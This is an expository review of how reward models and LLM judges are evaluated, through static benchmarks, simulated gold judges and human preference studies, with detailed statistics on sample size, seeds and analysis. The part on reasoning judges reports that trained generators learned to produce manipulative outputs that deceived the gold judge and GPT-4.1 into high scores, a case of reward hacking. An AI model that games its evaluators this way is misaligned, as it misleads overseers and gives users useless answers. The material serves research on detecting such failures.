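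Taking the test responses from the model the researchers were going to optimize did not consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses made more difference. The most informative comparisons paired a highly ranked response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. The researchers think this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively and moves the generator towards answers near the top of the gold judge's ranking.

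The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may not hold for judges other than these ten. Reversing labels at random is an unusual way to make a judge worse, because real judges often have systematic faults, such as scoring long answers too highly. In another best-of-n test, the researchers trained judges on different amounts of the data rather than reversing labels. Accuracy predicted results much less well for these judges than for a group built on models of different sizes, possibly because these judges were too similar to one another.

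The choice of gold judge also affected whether the experiment found overoptimization. When the model trained on unaltered labels was the gold judge, quality under best-of-n hardly fell, even with heavy optimization. But quality declined for nearly all the imperfect judges when the gold judge was a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed.

### A plateau, and a penalty for mismatched models

The RewardBench 2 experiments used automatic tests in place of a gold judge. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models, then compared the trained models' average scores on nine benchmark tasks. The generator scored 54.1 before this training. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

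| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Generator after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the generator | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three matched but deliberately bad | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

A matched reward model comes from the same line of models as the generator, and its training data include the kind of prompts that PPO used. The nine ordinary matched models differed by almost 19 points in static accuracy, but the generators trained with them performed about equally well. The best generator, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine judges. The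 three bad models, which learned from reversed preferences, did much worse. RewardBench 2 could therefore help a developer reject a very bad judge, but not choose among adequate ones.

The mismatched reward models are a more serious problem for anyone who picks a judge from a leaderboard. The one with the highest score, 72.6, left the generator at 54.5, barely better than before training, yet it was the best of all 17 at choosing among 16 finished answers. Across a larger group of 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. High scores predicted success at selecting answers but not at training. The experiment with flipped labels showed a similar but less sharp difference between best-of-n and PPO.

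The "different model" in the last row was still closely related, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu generator both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, but they do not establish its cause. In a separate analysis, they found that reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, but they did not test whether this explains the poor training.

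They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. This is sensible given the results, although the evidence comes from five mismatched reward models and one generator. The plateau could also have two explanations other than the judges being equally good. The nine tasks may have missed differences that people would notice, since an answer can become clearer or better organised without becoming more correct. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each judge's training runs, so a judge whose generator improved and then collapsed would look as good as one whose generator stayed at its peak.

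### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the full simulated design again, with more capable models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores.

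The experiment tested whether a judge should reason before scoring. A non-reasoning judge learned to output the score directly. A reasoning judge first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then was trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge's scores were used to train several generators with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The gold judge then graded the generators on 1,000 new prompts.

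With a reasoning judge, one training run in this simulation took around 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which only ran the judge. Using a model in place of people avoids paying raters, but it still requires training a generator for every judge.

Liu and colleagues measured static agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which unlike plain accuracy gives a judge credit for coming close to the right score:

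alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Multiplied by 100, it gives 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What the gold judge's scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High final scores |
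| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High final scores |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The smaller judge could consult rubrics, which are lists of criteria the gold judge wrote for a particular prompt. Rubrics gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the highest agreement in the table, yet the generators trained with it still ended in reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often, but its generators scored very well. The last two rows are even harder to explain by static agreement, because their agreement scores differ by a twentieth of a point and their outcomes were opposite.

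The non-reasoning judges failed as Gao and colleagues had described. Most of the generators they trained eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall and led to a higher peak in the gold judge's scores, but adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall. Among the reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each score trained better generators than versions that wrote about 200 or 43.

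The high-scoring generators had learned to produce outputs that deceived the gold judge into giving high marks but would have been useless to the person who asked. Liu and colleagues discovered this when they read the answers, after the scores had seemed to show that developers should train judges to reason. They inspected 100 outputs from one of these generators and found the same behaviour in all of them. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly, which they take as a sign that the generators had discovered an effective strategy.

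The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative answers, because early trials had produced some. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target the new pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

A second automated grader also gave high scores to deceptive outputs. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 here compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its prompts and type of verdict differ from the gold judge's. The Llama-3.1-8B generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A Llama generator trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and also relied on deceptive outputs. Generators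 that started from two Qwen models did not match the first Llama generator's performance on the benchmark, so deception that works on one grader does not always transfer to another.

The simulation defined quality by the gold judge's scores, so the judges whose generators earned high scores counted as the best. Nothing in the simulation showed that this definition had failed. The researchers discovered the failure by reading the outputs. Their inspection was informal, without blind raters or votes, but it was enough to reverse the apparent conclusion about which judges worked.

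It also changes how to interpret the comparison between the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter judges. The experiment still shows that a judge with higher static agreement can lead to lower gold scores, but not that the 4-billion-parameter judge trained a better generator, because people might have disliked both generators' outputs. The reasoning judges may have succeeded because they learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that outputs that fooled one also fooled the other. That would fit with the fact that the judges that did not learn from the gold judge's reasoning failed. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in the training.

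### Less accurate verdicts that train better

A judge's usefulness can also depend on the form in which it gives its verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a paper from September 2026, kept the judge the same and changed how it reported its opinion. Their generators answered medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a weighted rubric, and the reward was

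reward = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total of the positive weights)

The judge marked each criterion true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. The researchers tried two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, with two small generators.

True-or-false verdicts produce many ties, which is a problem because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If six of eight answers to a question get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. If all eight get 0.8, the generator learns nothing from the group. This is the low reward variance problem again, caused here by a coarse scale. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings that Zhang and colleagues examined.

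With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced a higher-scoring generator in seven of eight comparisons, although they made the judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested. With the smaller judge, ratings made the verdicts more accurate in three of four settings but produced a higher-scoring generator in only three of eight comparisons.

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak support for a general advantage, since chance alone would produce at least 10 wins 23% of the time. Chance would produce at least seven wins out of eight only 3.5% of the time, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and they are not, because the researchers tested each trained generator on two sets of questions. Many of the differences were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

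In the paper's other comparisons, accuracy and usefulness moved together more often. Prompting the judge to give its verdict before its explanation produced the best generator in 12 of 16 cases and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. Prompting it to assess a whole rubric at once, to save computation, reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and improved the generator in only six of 16 comparisons. The evidence supports the authors' modest claim that accuracy and usefulness do not always align, but not a claim that accuracy is irrelevant.

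In this comparison, GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained generators and was also one of three models whose majority vote decided which of the judge's verdicts were correct. It was also the gold judge for Liu and colleagues, whose generators learned to deceive it. Nothing suggests that the generators in the medical and scientific experiment did the same, but a model grader's scores alone could not have ruled it out. A judge from the grader's own family might also share some of its preferences. It remains unknown whether doctors or scientists would have preferred the answers from generators trained with ratings.

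### Why a model cannot replace the raters

Simulation gives its strongest evidence when it supplies a counterexample. If close agreement on fixed data guaranteed a good generator, the guarantee should hold in the easiest case, where the same model writes the labels and gives the final grades. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics failed in that case. So whoever the annotator is, a judge can agree closely with that annotator on stored answers and still train a generator whose answers the annotator grades poorly. This conclusion does not require the gold judge to resemble people.

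Researchers can also use simulation to isolate causes by changing one factor, such as how many labels are wrong, whether the judge reasons or how fine its scale is, and holding everything else steady. Doing this with human raters would require a new round of ratings for each change. Across the experiments, for instance, static accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results, so developers have good reason to check those two uses separately.

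A favourable result is much harder to trust, because it depends on the gold judge rating the optimized answers as people would. Researchers could first check the gold judge against human labels, but doing so on stored answers would only measure static accuracy again and miss the same problems. Using a different model for the final grading helps only if that model has different weaknesses, and GPT-4.1 shared at least one with gpt-oss-120b.

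A larger simulation cannot correct this error either. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in 48% of comparisons, but a gold judge chooses A in 55% because it is biased towards A's style. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the researchers would be very confident in the wrong conclusion that A is better. A few hundred human votes would give a noisier estimate, but it would be centred on 48%.

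The same gap exists outside simulated experiments, when developers release a new judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced the family of reward models that includes the 8-billion-parameter leader on RewardBench 2. People verified preference labels used to build the judge, but the paper relied on automated benchmarks to check the answers the judge helped produce.

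## How to design and analyse the human study

Suppose a team has two judges, A and B, and wants people to decide which one trains the better generator. The team can attribute the result to the judges only if nothing else differed between the two training runs, so much of the work is in setting up those runs, before anyone votes.

### Training both generators on equal terms

With DPO, the two judges can share the stored answers they score, as well as the starting model and the prompts. In their experiment with nine judges, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt once and had all the judges score them. They took the rejected answer from a randomly drawn place in each judge's ranking, using the same draw for every judge so that none got more instructive pairs by luck.

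The team can match less in reinforcement learning, because the generators diverge once their weights change and the judges then score different answers. This divergence is part of the effect the team wants to measure. The team can still match the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the limit on answer length.

At the same KL penalty τ, a judge whose scores are more spread out puts more pressure on its generator. To equalise the pressure, the team can rescale the scores so that both judges have the same standard deviation over the starting generator's answers, or it can tune τ separately for each judge. If it tunes τ, it should try the same number of settings for A and B. Otherwise it may compare the best of twenty attempts with A to the first attempt with B.

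### Choosing the checkpoint

Training leaves a series of saved versions of each generator, called checkpoints, and the team has to decide which ones people will rate.

Comparing the generators after an equal number of training steps is simple and keeps compute roughly constant. But judges with a higher reward variance can change a generator faster, so after 500 steps A's generator might be past its peak quality while B's is still improving. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting model controls for this difference in speed and shows which judge improves quality more for the same amount of change. However, it hides an advantage of A if A is reliable enough for developers to train against it for longer.

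The third option is to compare the best checkpoint of each judge's generator. This is closest to what developers do, since they release the best version they can find, but the result depends on how the checkpoints are chosen. Choosing each generator's checkpoint by its own judge's score tends to select a late one, because that score often keeps rising during overoptimization. If both are chosen by A's score, raters will see the version of B's generator that A scores highest, which may not be the one people like best. Using a third automated judge's score favours whichever of A and B shares that judge's errors.

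Human votes avoid these problems but add random error. Suppose A's generator has ten checkpoints that would all win 50% of votes against a fixed opponent, and the team collects 200 votes on each. The standard error of each win rate is 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 5.4 points too high on average. A generator no better than its opponent then appears to win 55% of the time. If B's generator has only three such checkpoints, its highest win rate will be about 3 points too high on average, so A gets a lead of 2.4 points from chance alone.

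The remedy is to offer the same number of checkpoints for each judge, choose the best one for each using one set of votes, and then rate the chosen checkpoints with new votes on new prompts. The scores that Malik and colleagues reported for each judge's best checkpoint probably include some luck of this kind. A team with more money can have people rate several checkpoints from each run, such as those at 2, 5 and 10 nats from the starting model, to see whether the ranking of the judges changes as optimization gets stronger.

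### Controls

Even if A's generator beats B's 55% of the time, both could be worse than the model they started from. The first control is therefore that starting model, without any training from a judge.

A generator trained only to write longer answers makes a more demanding control. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained generators with PPO on a reward that ignored what the answers said:

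reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of the target length scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. The researchers compared this length score with an ordinary learned reward model and with picking the longest of eight answers from the starting generator. The table gives win rates against the starting generator on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
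|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better than the length formula in two of the three cases, and only slightly better in the third. The last column shows that length alone does not explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and gained nothing, while the generator trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways too. All these votes came from prompted language models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such annotators may also be biased towards length. The experiment is still a good reason to include a generator trained on length as a control, because without one a 58% win rate is weak evidence that a judge measures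 quality.

A model trained on random rewards can serve as another control, since it shows how much of a change comes from the training procedure alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used this control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with a real reward cut the share of answers that lacked the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while training on random rewards left that share roughly unchanged.

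Finally, the team can pay people to label the same pairs of answers that the judges labelled, and train a generator on those labels. If this generator and A's do equally well, replacing people with A caused no loss of quality that raters could notice. If training on the human labels also fails to improve the starting generator, the problem is probably the prompts or the training recipe.

### Prompts, blinding and questions for the raters

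The rating prompts should not appear in the judges' training data, the generators' training prompts or the prompts used to choose checkpoints. They should also resemble the requests the generator will get in use, although a narrower set makes differences easier to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared votes from Chatbot Arena with votes on the fixed prompts of MT-Bench. For the same pairs of models, the variance in win rate from prompt to prompt was typically about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena. A team with few raters may reasonably choose a curated set if it limits its conclusion to that kind of prompt.

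Raters should not know which judge trained which generator, and a computer should randomly decide for each vote which answer appears on the left. Otherwise a preference for the answer on the left would favour one generator. Hiding the names may not be enough if one generator has a recognisable habit, such as closing every answer with a summary. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, raters guessed whether a model or a clinician had written each answer, and the researchers then looked at the quality scores separately for each guess. A team comparing judges could ask its raters whether they had begun to recognise one of the two generators.

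Raters can choose between two answers or score each answer on a scale. Scales show how large a difference is, and one person can score several generators. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised fine-tuning, each participant gave 16 ratings from 0 to 100, covering four models in four subject areas. But people use scales differently, and the step from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale need not equal the step from 4 to 5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that treating such steps as equal makes real differences harder to detect. It also cites a calculation that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 perfect judgments. For two generators, it is usually better for the main question to ask raters to choose between paired answers, and the team can add separate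 questions about accuracy or clarity.

Raters also need a way to say that two answers are equally good. Suppose 20% of votes are ties and A's generator wins 55% of the rest. The win rate is 55% if the team drops the ties and 54% if it counts each tie as half a win. Both conventions are legitimate and the statistical test gives much the same result, but the team should pick one before seeing the votes. Lee found that ties are most common between closely matched models. Two generators trained from the same model are likely to be closely matched, so the team should expect many ties.

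### Who should rate, and how much they should agree

Ordinary users are the right raters if the question is which generator they prefer. They are a poor choice if only a doctor or a lawyer would notice an answer's main faults, because a generator can learn to write answers that persuade people without being correct. Experts cost more, so studies that use them tend to be small. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which concerns the meaning of legal sentences, used five paid experts to rate the texts. It estimates a statistical power of 0.33 for a comparison of its two best automatic measures, meaning a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference in question. It also reports whether the evaluators were experts, whether they were paid and whether the researchers already knew them, which readers need to know to judge any human study.

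Raters can disagree because they want different things from an answer, so agreement between them is an imperfect measure of their quality, though it is often used as one. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike two votes on the same prompt are than two votes on different prompts. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if everyone who sees a given pair of answers votes the same way. When the two generators are evenly matched overall, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 means that two raters who see the same pair of answers pick the same winner 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

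Very low agreement can also mean that raters are clicking at random, so the team should check for this by including a few pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. But if the second and third raters nearly always agree with the first, their votes add little information about the generators, and the team would learn more by giving those raters new prompts.

### Adjusting for length and style

If A's generator writes longer answers and wins, raters may have preferred its answers only for their length. The team can check this by comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much their reward models' scores had risen within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain remained, so nearly all of it came from a shift towards longer answers. The remaining share was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions.

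Another approach keeps all the votes and estimates the effect of length with a regression:

log odds that A's answer wins = advantage at equal length + b × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

In an invented example, A's generator wins 58% of votes, for log odds of 0.32. Its answers are 100 words longer on average, and in the regression, 100 extra words add 0.20 to the log odds. The advantage at equal length is then 0.12, or a win rate of 53%. The regression can also adjust for other features of style, such as headings and lists. The diabetes study added word count to its models of 1-to-5 quality scores to adjust for length.

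The adjusted figure of 53% is not necessarily closer to the truth. If judge A taught its generator to add a missing step or a necessary warning, those additions make the answers both longer and better, and the adjustment removes part of that improvement from the result. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a legitimate aim because longer answers may be more informative. A regression can't separate a preference for useful detail from a preference for padding. The unadjusted win rate shows which generator people preferred, and the adjusted one shows how much of that preference depended on features that a developer could produce without judge A. A careful report gives both, with the unadjusted figure as the main result unless the team decided otherwise beforehand.

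Preventing the length difference during training would be cleaner, but it is hard. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length or left out long answers, the reward often failed to rise.

### How many votes the study needs

If raters have no overall preference, the win rate from n independent votes will vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives the formula that Lee uses:

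n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × margin²)

where the margin is the true win rate minus 0.5. For a true win rate of 55%, the margin is 0.05 and n is about 780. For a 90% chance of detection, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Gap in Arena Score | Untied votes, 80% power | Untied votes, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
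| 65% | 108 | 90 | 120 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If a fifth of the votes are ties, the team needs 975 votes to get 780 untied ones.

Human evaluations of language models have often been much smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% had used 100 items or fewer. With one vote on each of 100 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true win rate is about 64%. If the true rate is 55%, the chance falls to about 17%, and when the study does detect the difference, the measured win rate will be at least 60%, which at least doubles the true margin over 50%. The same paper found that reported improvements were smaller in studies with larger samples, which is consistent with this kind of exaggeration.

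The formula assumes independent votes, but two raters who see the same pair of answers react to the same strengths and faults. With m votes per prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three raters per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the team needs about 1,250 votes instead of 780, spread over some 420 prompts. With only 100 prompts, even unlimited raters would provide no more information than 333 independent votes. Collecting one vote per prompt is therefore the most efficient plan, and voting on Chatbot Arena nearly follows it. When Lee allowed for repeated prompts there, the standard errors hardly changed. A smaller set of prompts with three votes each is still useful for measuring agreement.

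Votes from the same rater are also correlated. If each person casts 30 votes and the intraclass correlation within a person is just 0.02, the same formula gives a factor of 1.58. Recruiting more people and asking each for fewer votes reduces this factor.

Direct comparisons save votes too. Suppose the team compares each generator only with the starting model, and A's generator wins 57% of the time while B's wins 50%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes a sample-size calculation for telling these two proportions apart, which gives 796 observations per group, or 1,592 in all. The Bradley-Terry model implies that A's generator would also beat B's 57% of the time, and a direct comparison needs only about 400 votes to detect this. The paper notes that its calculation assumes independent observations, although its own data contain repeated measurements,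 so 796 is only an approximate guide.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 untied votes to estimate the margin. In one of his examples, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 votes implies that the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. That estimate is imprecise because the standard error with 50 votes is 7 points. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and a rate of 70% would need only 66 votes. A pilot is more useful for finding out how often raters choose a tie and whether they understand the instructions. The team can then base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change its decision about which judge to use. Lee also proves that optimising how votes are divided among prompt types doesn't substantially reduce the number needed when all types are about equally informative, which was usually the case in his data.

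With several judges, the team may care more about the whole ranking than about any one pair, and can choose the number of participants by simulation instead of using the formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) had 24 systems to rank and planned for 30 pairwise choices per person. It simulated studies of different sizes and found that 80 participants was the smallest number that recovered the ranking at least 90% of the time. The actual study recruited 106 people and collected 3,180 judgments.

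### Why more votes cannot replace more training runs

All these calculations are about two particular generators. If the team retrained with judge A and changed only the random seed, it would get a different generator. The seed affects the order of the training data, the starting values of any added weights and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the generator samples.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times with the same data and settings. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This variation was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain during weeks of work to improve their training data. Two runs scored nearly the same and the third scored far lower, so the cause may be an occasional failure more than steady random variation.

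The experiment in *Why2Speak* (2026) is closer to a comparison of judges, because it repeated reinforcement learning three times with each of two reward objectives. On one measure of the trained models' behaviour, runs with the first objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and runs with the second scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one run per objective, either could have appeared better.

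Other experiments found much less variation. In *PRIOR* (2026), which compares two starting points for reinforcement learning, one averaged 69.58% over three runs and the other 67.47%, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. The first scored higher every time. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write code and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the variation between seeds differed sixfold across three models and five training methods, from 0.012 to 0.076 on a score of political agreement.

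Noisy feedback may add to the variation between runs, which matters when comparing imperfect judges. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three runs of Llama 2 in which 40% of the training labels were wrong. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed. All of these experiments scored models with automatic tests, so a team still has to measure how much human win rates vary between runs in its own set-up.

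Suppose judges A and B are equally good on average, but the true win rate of a generator trained with A over one trained with B varies between pairs of training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The team trains one generator with each judge and runs a significance test that treats the votes as the only source of randomness.

| Independent votes | Standard error from votes alone | Standard error including training runs | Chance of naming a better judge |
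|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 32% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 3.1 points | 65% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | 88% |

The total standard error can't fall below 3 points, however many people vote. Extra votes help the team detect that one of these two generators really is slightly better. That makes a wrong conclusion more likely, because the team may attribute the difference to the judges when it came from the seeds.

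Only more runs can lower this floor. If the team trains k generators with each judge and compares them in k separate pairs, then

standard error = √( (3 points)²/k + (50 points)²/(total votes) )

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average win rate of 55%, the team needs about 13,500 votes with three runs per judge, 1,800 with five and 1,100 with ten. With one or two runs, no number of votes is enough. These figures assume that the team already knows the standard deviation is 3 points. If it has to estimate the standard deviation from a few runs, it will need more runs or votes. In a similar calculation for their benchmark, at 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm one half that size. Both were more than their resources allowed.

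Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four generators with feedback from a prompted judge and report a standard deviation over three runs for every score. They report one even for the starting models, before training, so at least those standard deviations must come from evaluating the same model three times. Readers can't assume such an error bar measures variation between training runs unless the paper says so.

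### Analysing the votes

A mixed-effects model handles repeated prompts, raters and training runs in a single analysis. For pairwise votes it can take the form

log odds that A's answer wins = μ + prompt effect + rater effect + run effect

where μ is A's average advantage. Each of the other terms raises or lowers the odds for one particular prompt, rater or pair of training runs. The model treats these effects as random draws and estimates how widely each kind varies, so the uncertainty about μ reflects the number of prompts, people and runs as well as the number of votes. *ScholarEval* (2025), in which experts rated assessments of research ideas, gives the basic reason for such a model. When one person contributes several items the observations are no longer independent, so an ordinary t-test does not apply, and some raters are consistently more generous than others.

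The team could instead calculate the win rate in the usual way and use cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for groups of related votes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to report the number of groups and the intraclass correlation with either method. It cites a finding that ignoring the grouping can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

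Neither method can make up for too few runs. With one run per judge, every vote involves the same pair of generators, so the run effect can't be separated from μ. If the analyst leaves the run effect out, software will still produce a narrow interval, but it describes only those two generators.

With only a handful of training runs, it is often safer to use a simpler calculation that treats each pair's win rate as one data point. Suppose a team trains five generators with judge A and five with judge B, pairs them up, and collects 400 votes on each pair. A's generators win 58%, 51%, 57%, 49% and 60% of the votes, an average of 55%. Treating all 2,000 votes as independent gives a 95% interval of 52.8% to 57.2%, which excludes 50% and so seems to show that A is better. The five win rates, however, have a standard deviation of 4.7 points and a standard error of 2.1. A t-test on five values multiplies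 the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 49.1% to 60.9%. This interval includes 50%, so the results favour A but do not rule out that the judges are equally good.

If the generators have separate scores instead of paired win rates, Welch's t-test can compare the two groups without assuming equal variance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the test based on a 2018 study by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, which also examined how often the bootstrap, a resampling method, gives false positives with few seeds.

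The choice of analysis can change a study's conclusion. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), comparing models item by item showed differences on chrF++, a text-overlap score. When the researchers based their intervals on the variation between seeds, none of those differences remained clear. Both results can be correct, because the item-by-item comparison describes the models they had trained, while the seed-based intervals describe what their training would tend to produce.

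### Testing whether two judges are equivalent

Suppose 200 people vote and A's generator wins 52% of the time. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from 45% to 59%, so A's generator could still be much better. Lee stresses that failing to detect a difference often means only that the study was too small. A team that wants to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one needs positive evidence that the two give similar results.

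To run an equivalence test, the team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. If the margin is 3 points, the team runs one test of whether the win rate is above 47% and another of whether it is below 53%, each at the 5% level. It concludes that the generators are equivalent if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% interval lies entirely between 47% and 53%. The team must set the margin before it sees the votes, since otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to fit the result.

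If the true win rate is 50%, an equivalence test needs about 2,400 independent votes to have an 80% chance of success with a margin of 3 points, and about 860 with a margin of 5. Showing that the judges are equivalent is much harder because results vary between training runs. With one run per judge and the earlier standard deviation of 3 points, the 90% interval extends at least 4.9 points to each side, so the test can never succeed with a 3-point margin, however many votes are collected. With 20 runs per judge, about 4,200 votes in total would give an 80% chance of success with that margin.

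Ties should count as half-wins here, not be dropped. If 90% of votes are ties and A's generator wins 60% of the rest, dropping the ties makes the generators look quite different. Counting them as half-wins gives A's generator 51%, which better reflects how rarely anyone would notice a difference. The team should also show that its raters could have detected a difference if there had been one. Careless raters will make almost any two generators look equivalent, so the same raters should compare two generators already known to differ in quality.

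### What each claim requires

Some claims depend more on the number of judges than on the number of votes. A test of whether static accuracy predicts the results of training gets only one data point from each judge. With nine judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to differ significantly from zero. Detecting a true correlation of 0.7 with 80% power takes about 14 judges, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 29.

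To support a claim that judge A is accurate, the team needs human labels on the kinds of answers A will score, but it doesn't need to compare trained generators. If the team has already run the human study, it can have A score the same pairs and count how often A's verdicts match the human votes.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A trained a better generator here | Matched training, one run per judge, and enough blind votes on new prompts, with an analysis that allows for repeated prompts and raters |
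| A is the better judge for training in general | Several runs per judge, repeated with different starting models, prompts and training methods, with an analysis that treats runs and set-ups as sources of variation |
| A and B are equivalent | A margin set in advance, a 90% interval entirely inside it, several runs per judge, ties counted, and proof that the raters could detect a known difference |
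| Static accuracy predicts outcomes | Many judges, all tested on the same fixed preference data, each with human-rated generators trained in the same way |
| A is accurate | Agreement with human labels on answers like those A will score, including answers from generators optimized against A |

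## Nine reward models, nine generators and 12,190 votes

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues ran an actual experiment rather than a simulation. They trained nine generators, each with a different reward model, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their responses. They wanted to know which static measures would have predicted how voters ranked the generators, and they built those measures into a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which they presented at ICLR in 2025.

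### What the benchmark measures

Half of PPE consists of human votes. Frick and colleagues took 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 strong models, with each model appearing about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and 55% are in English. Ties do not count towards a judge's accuracy.

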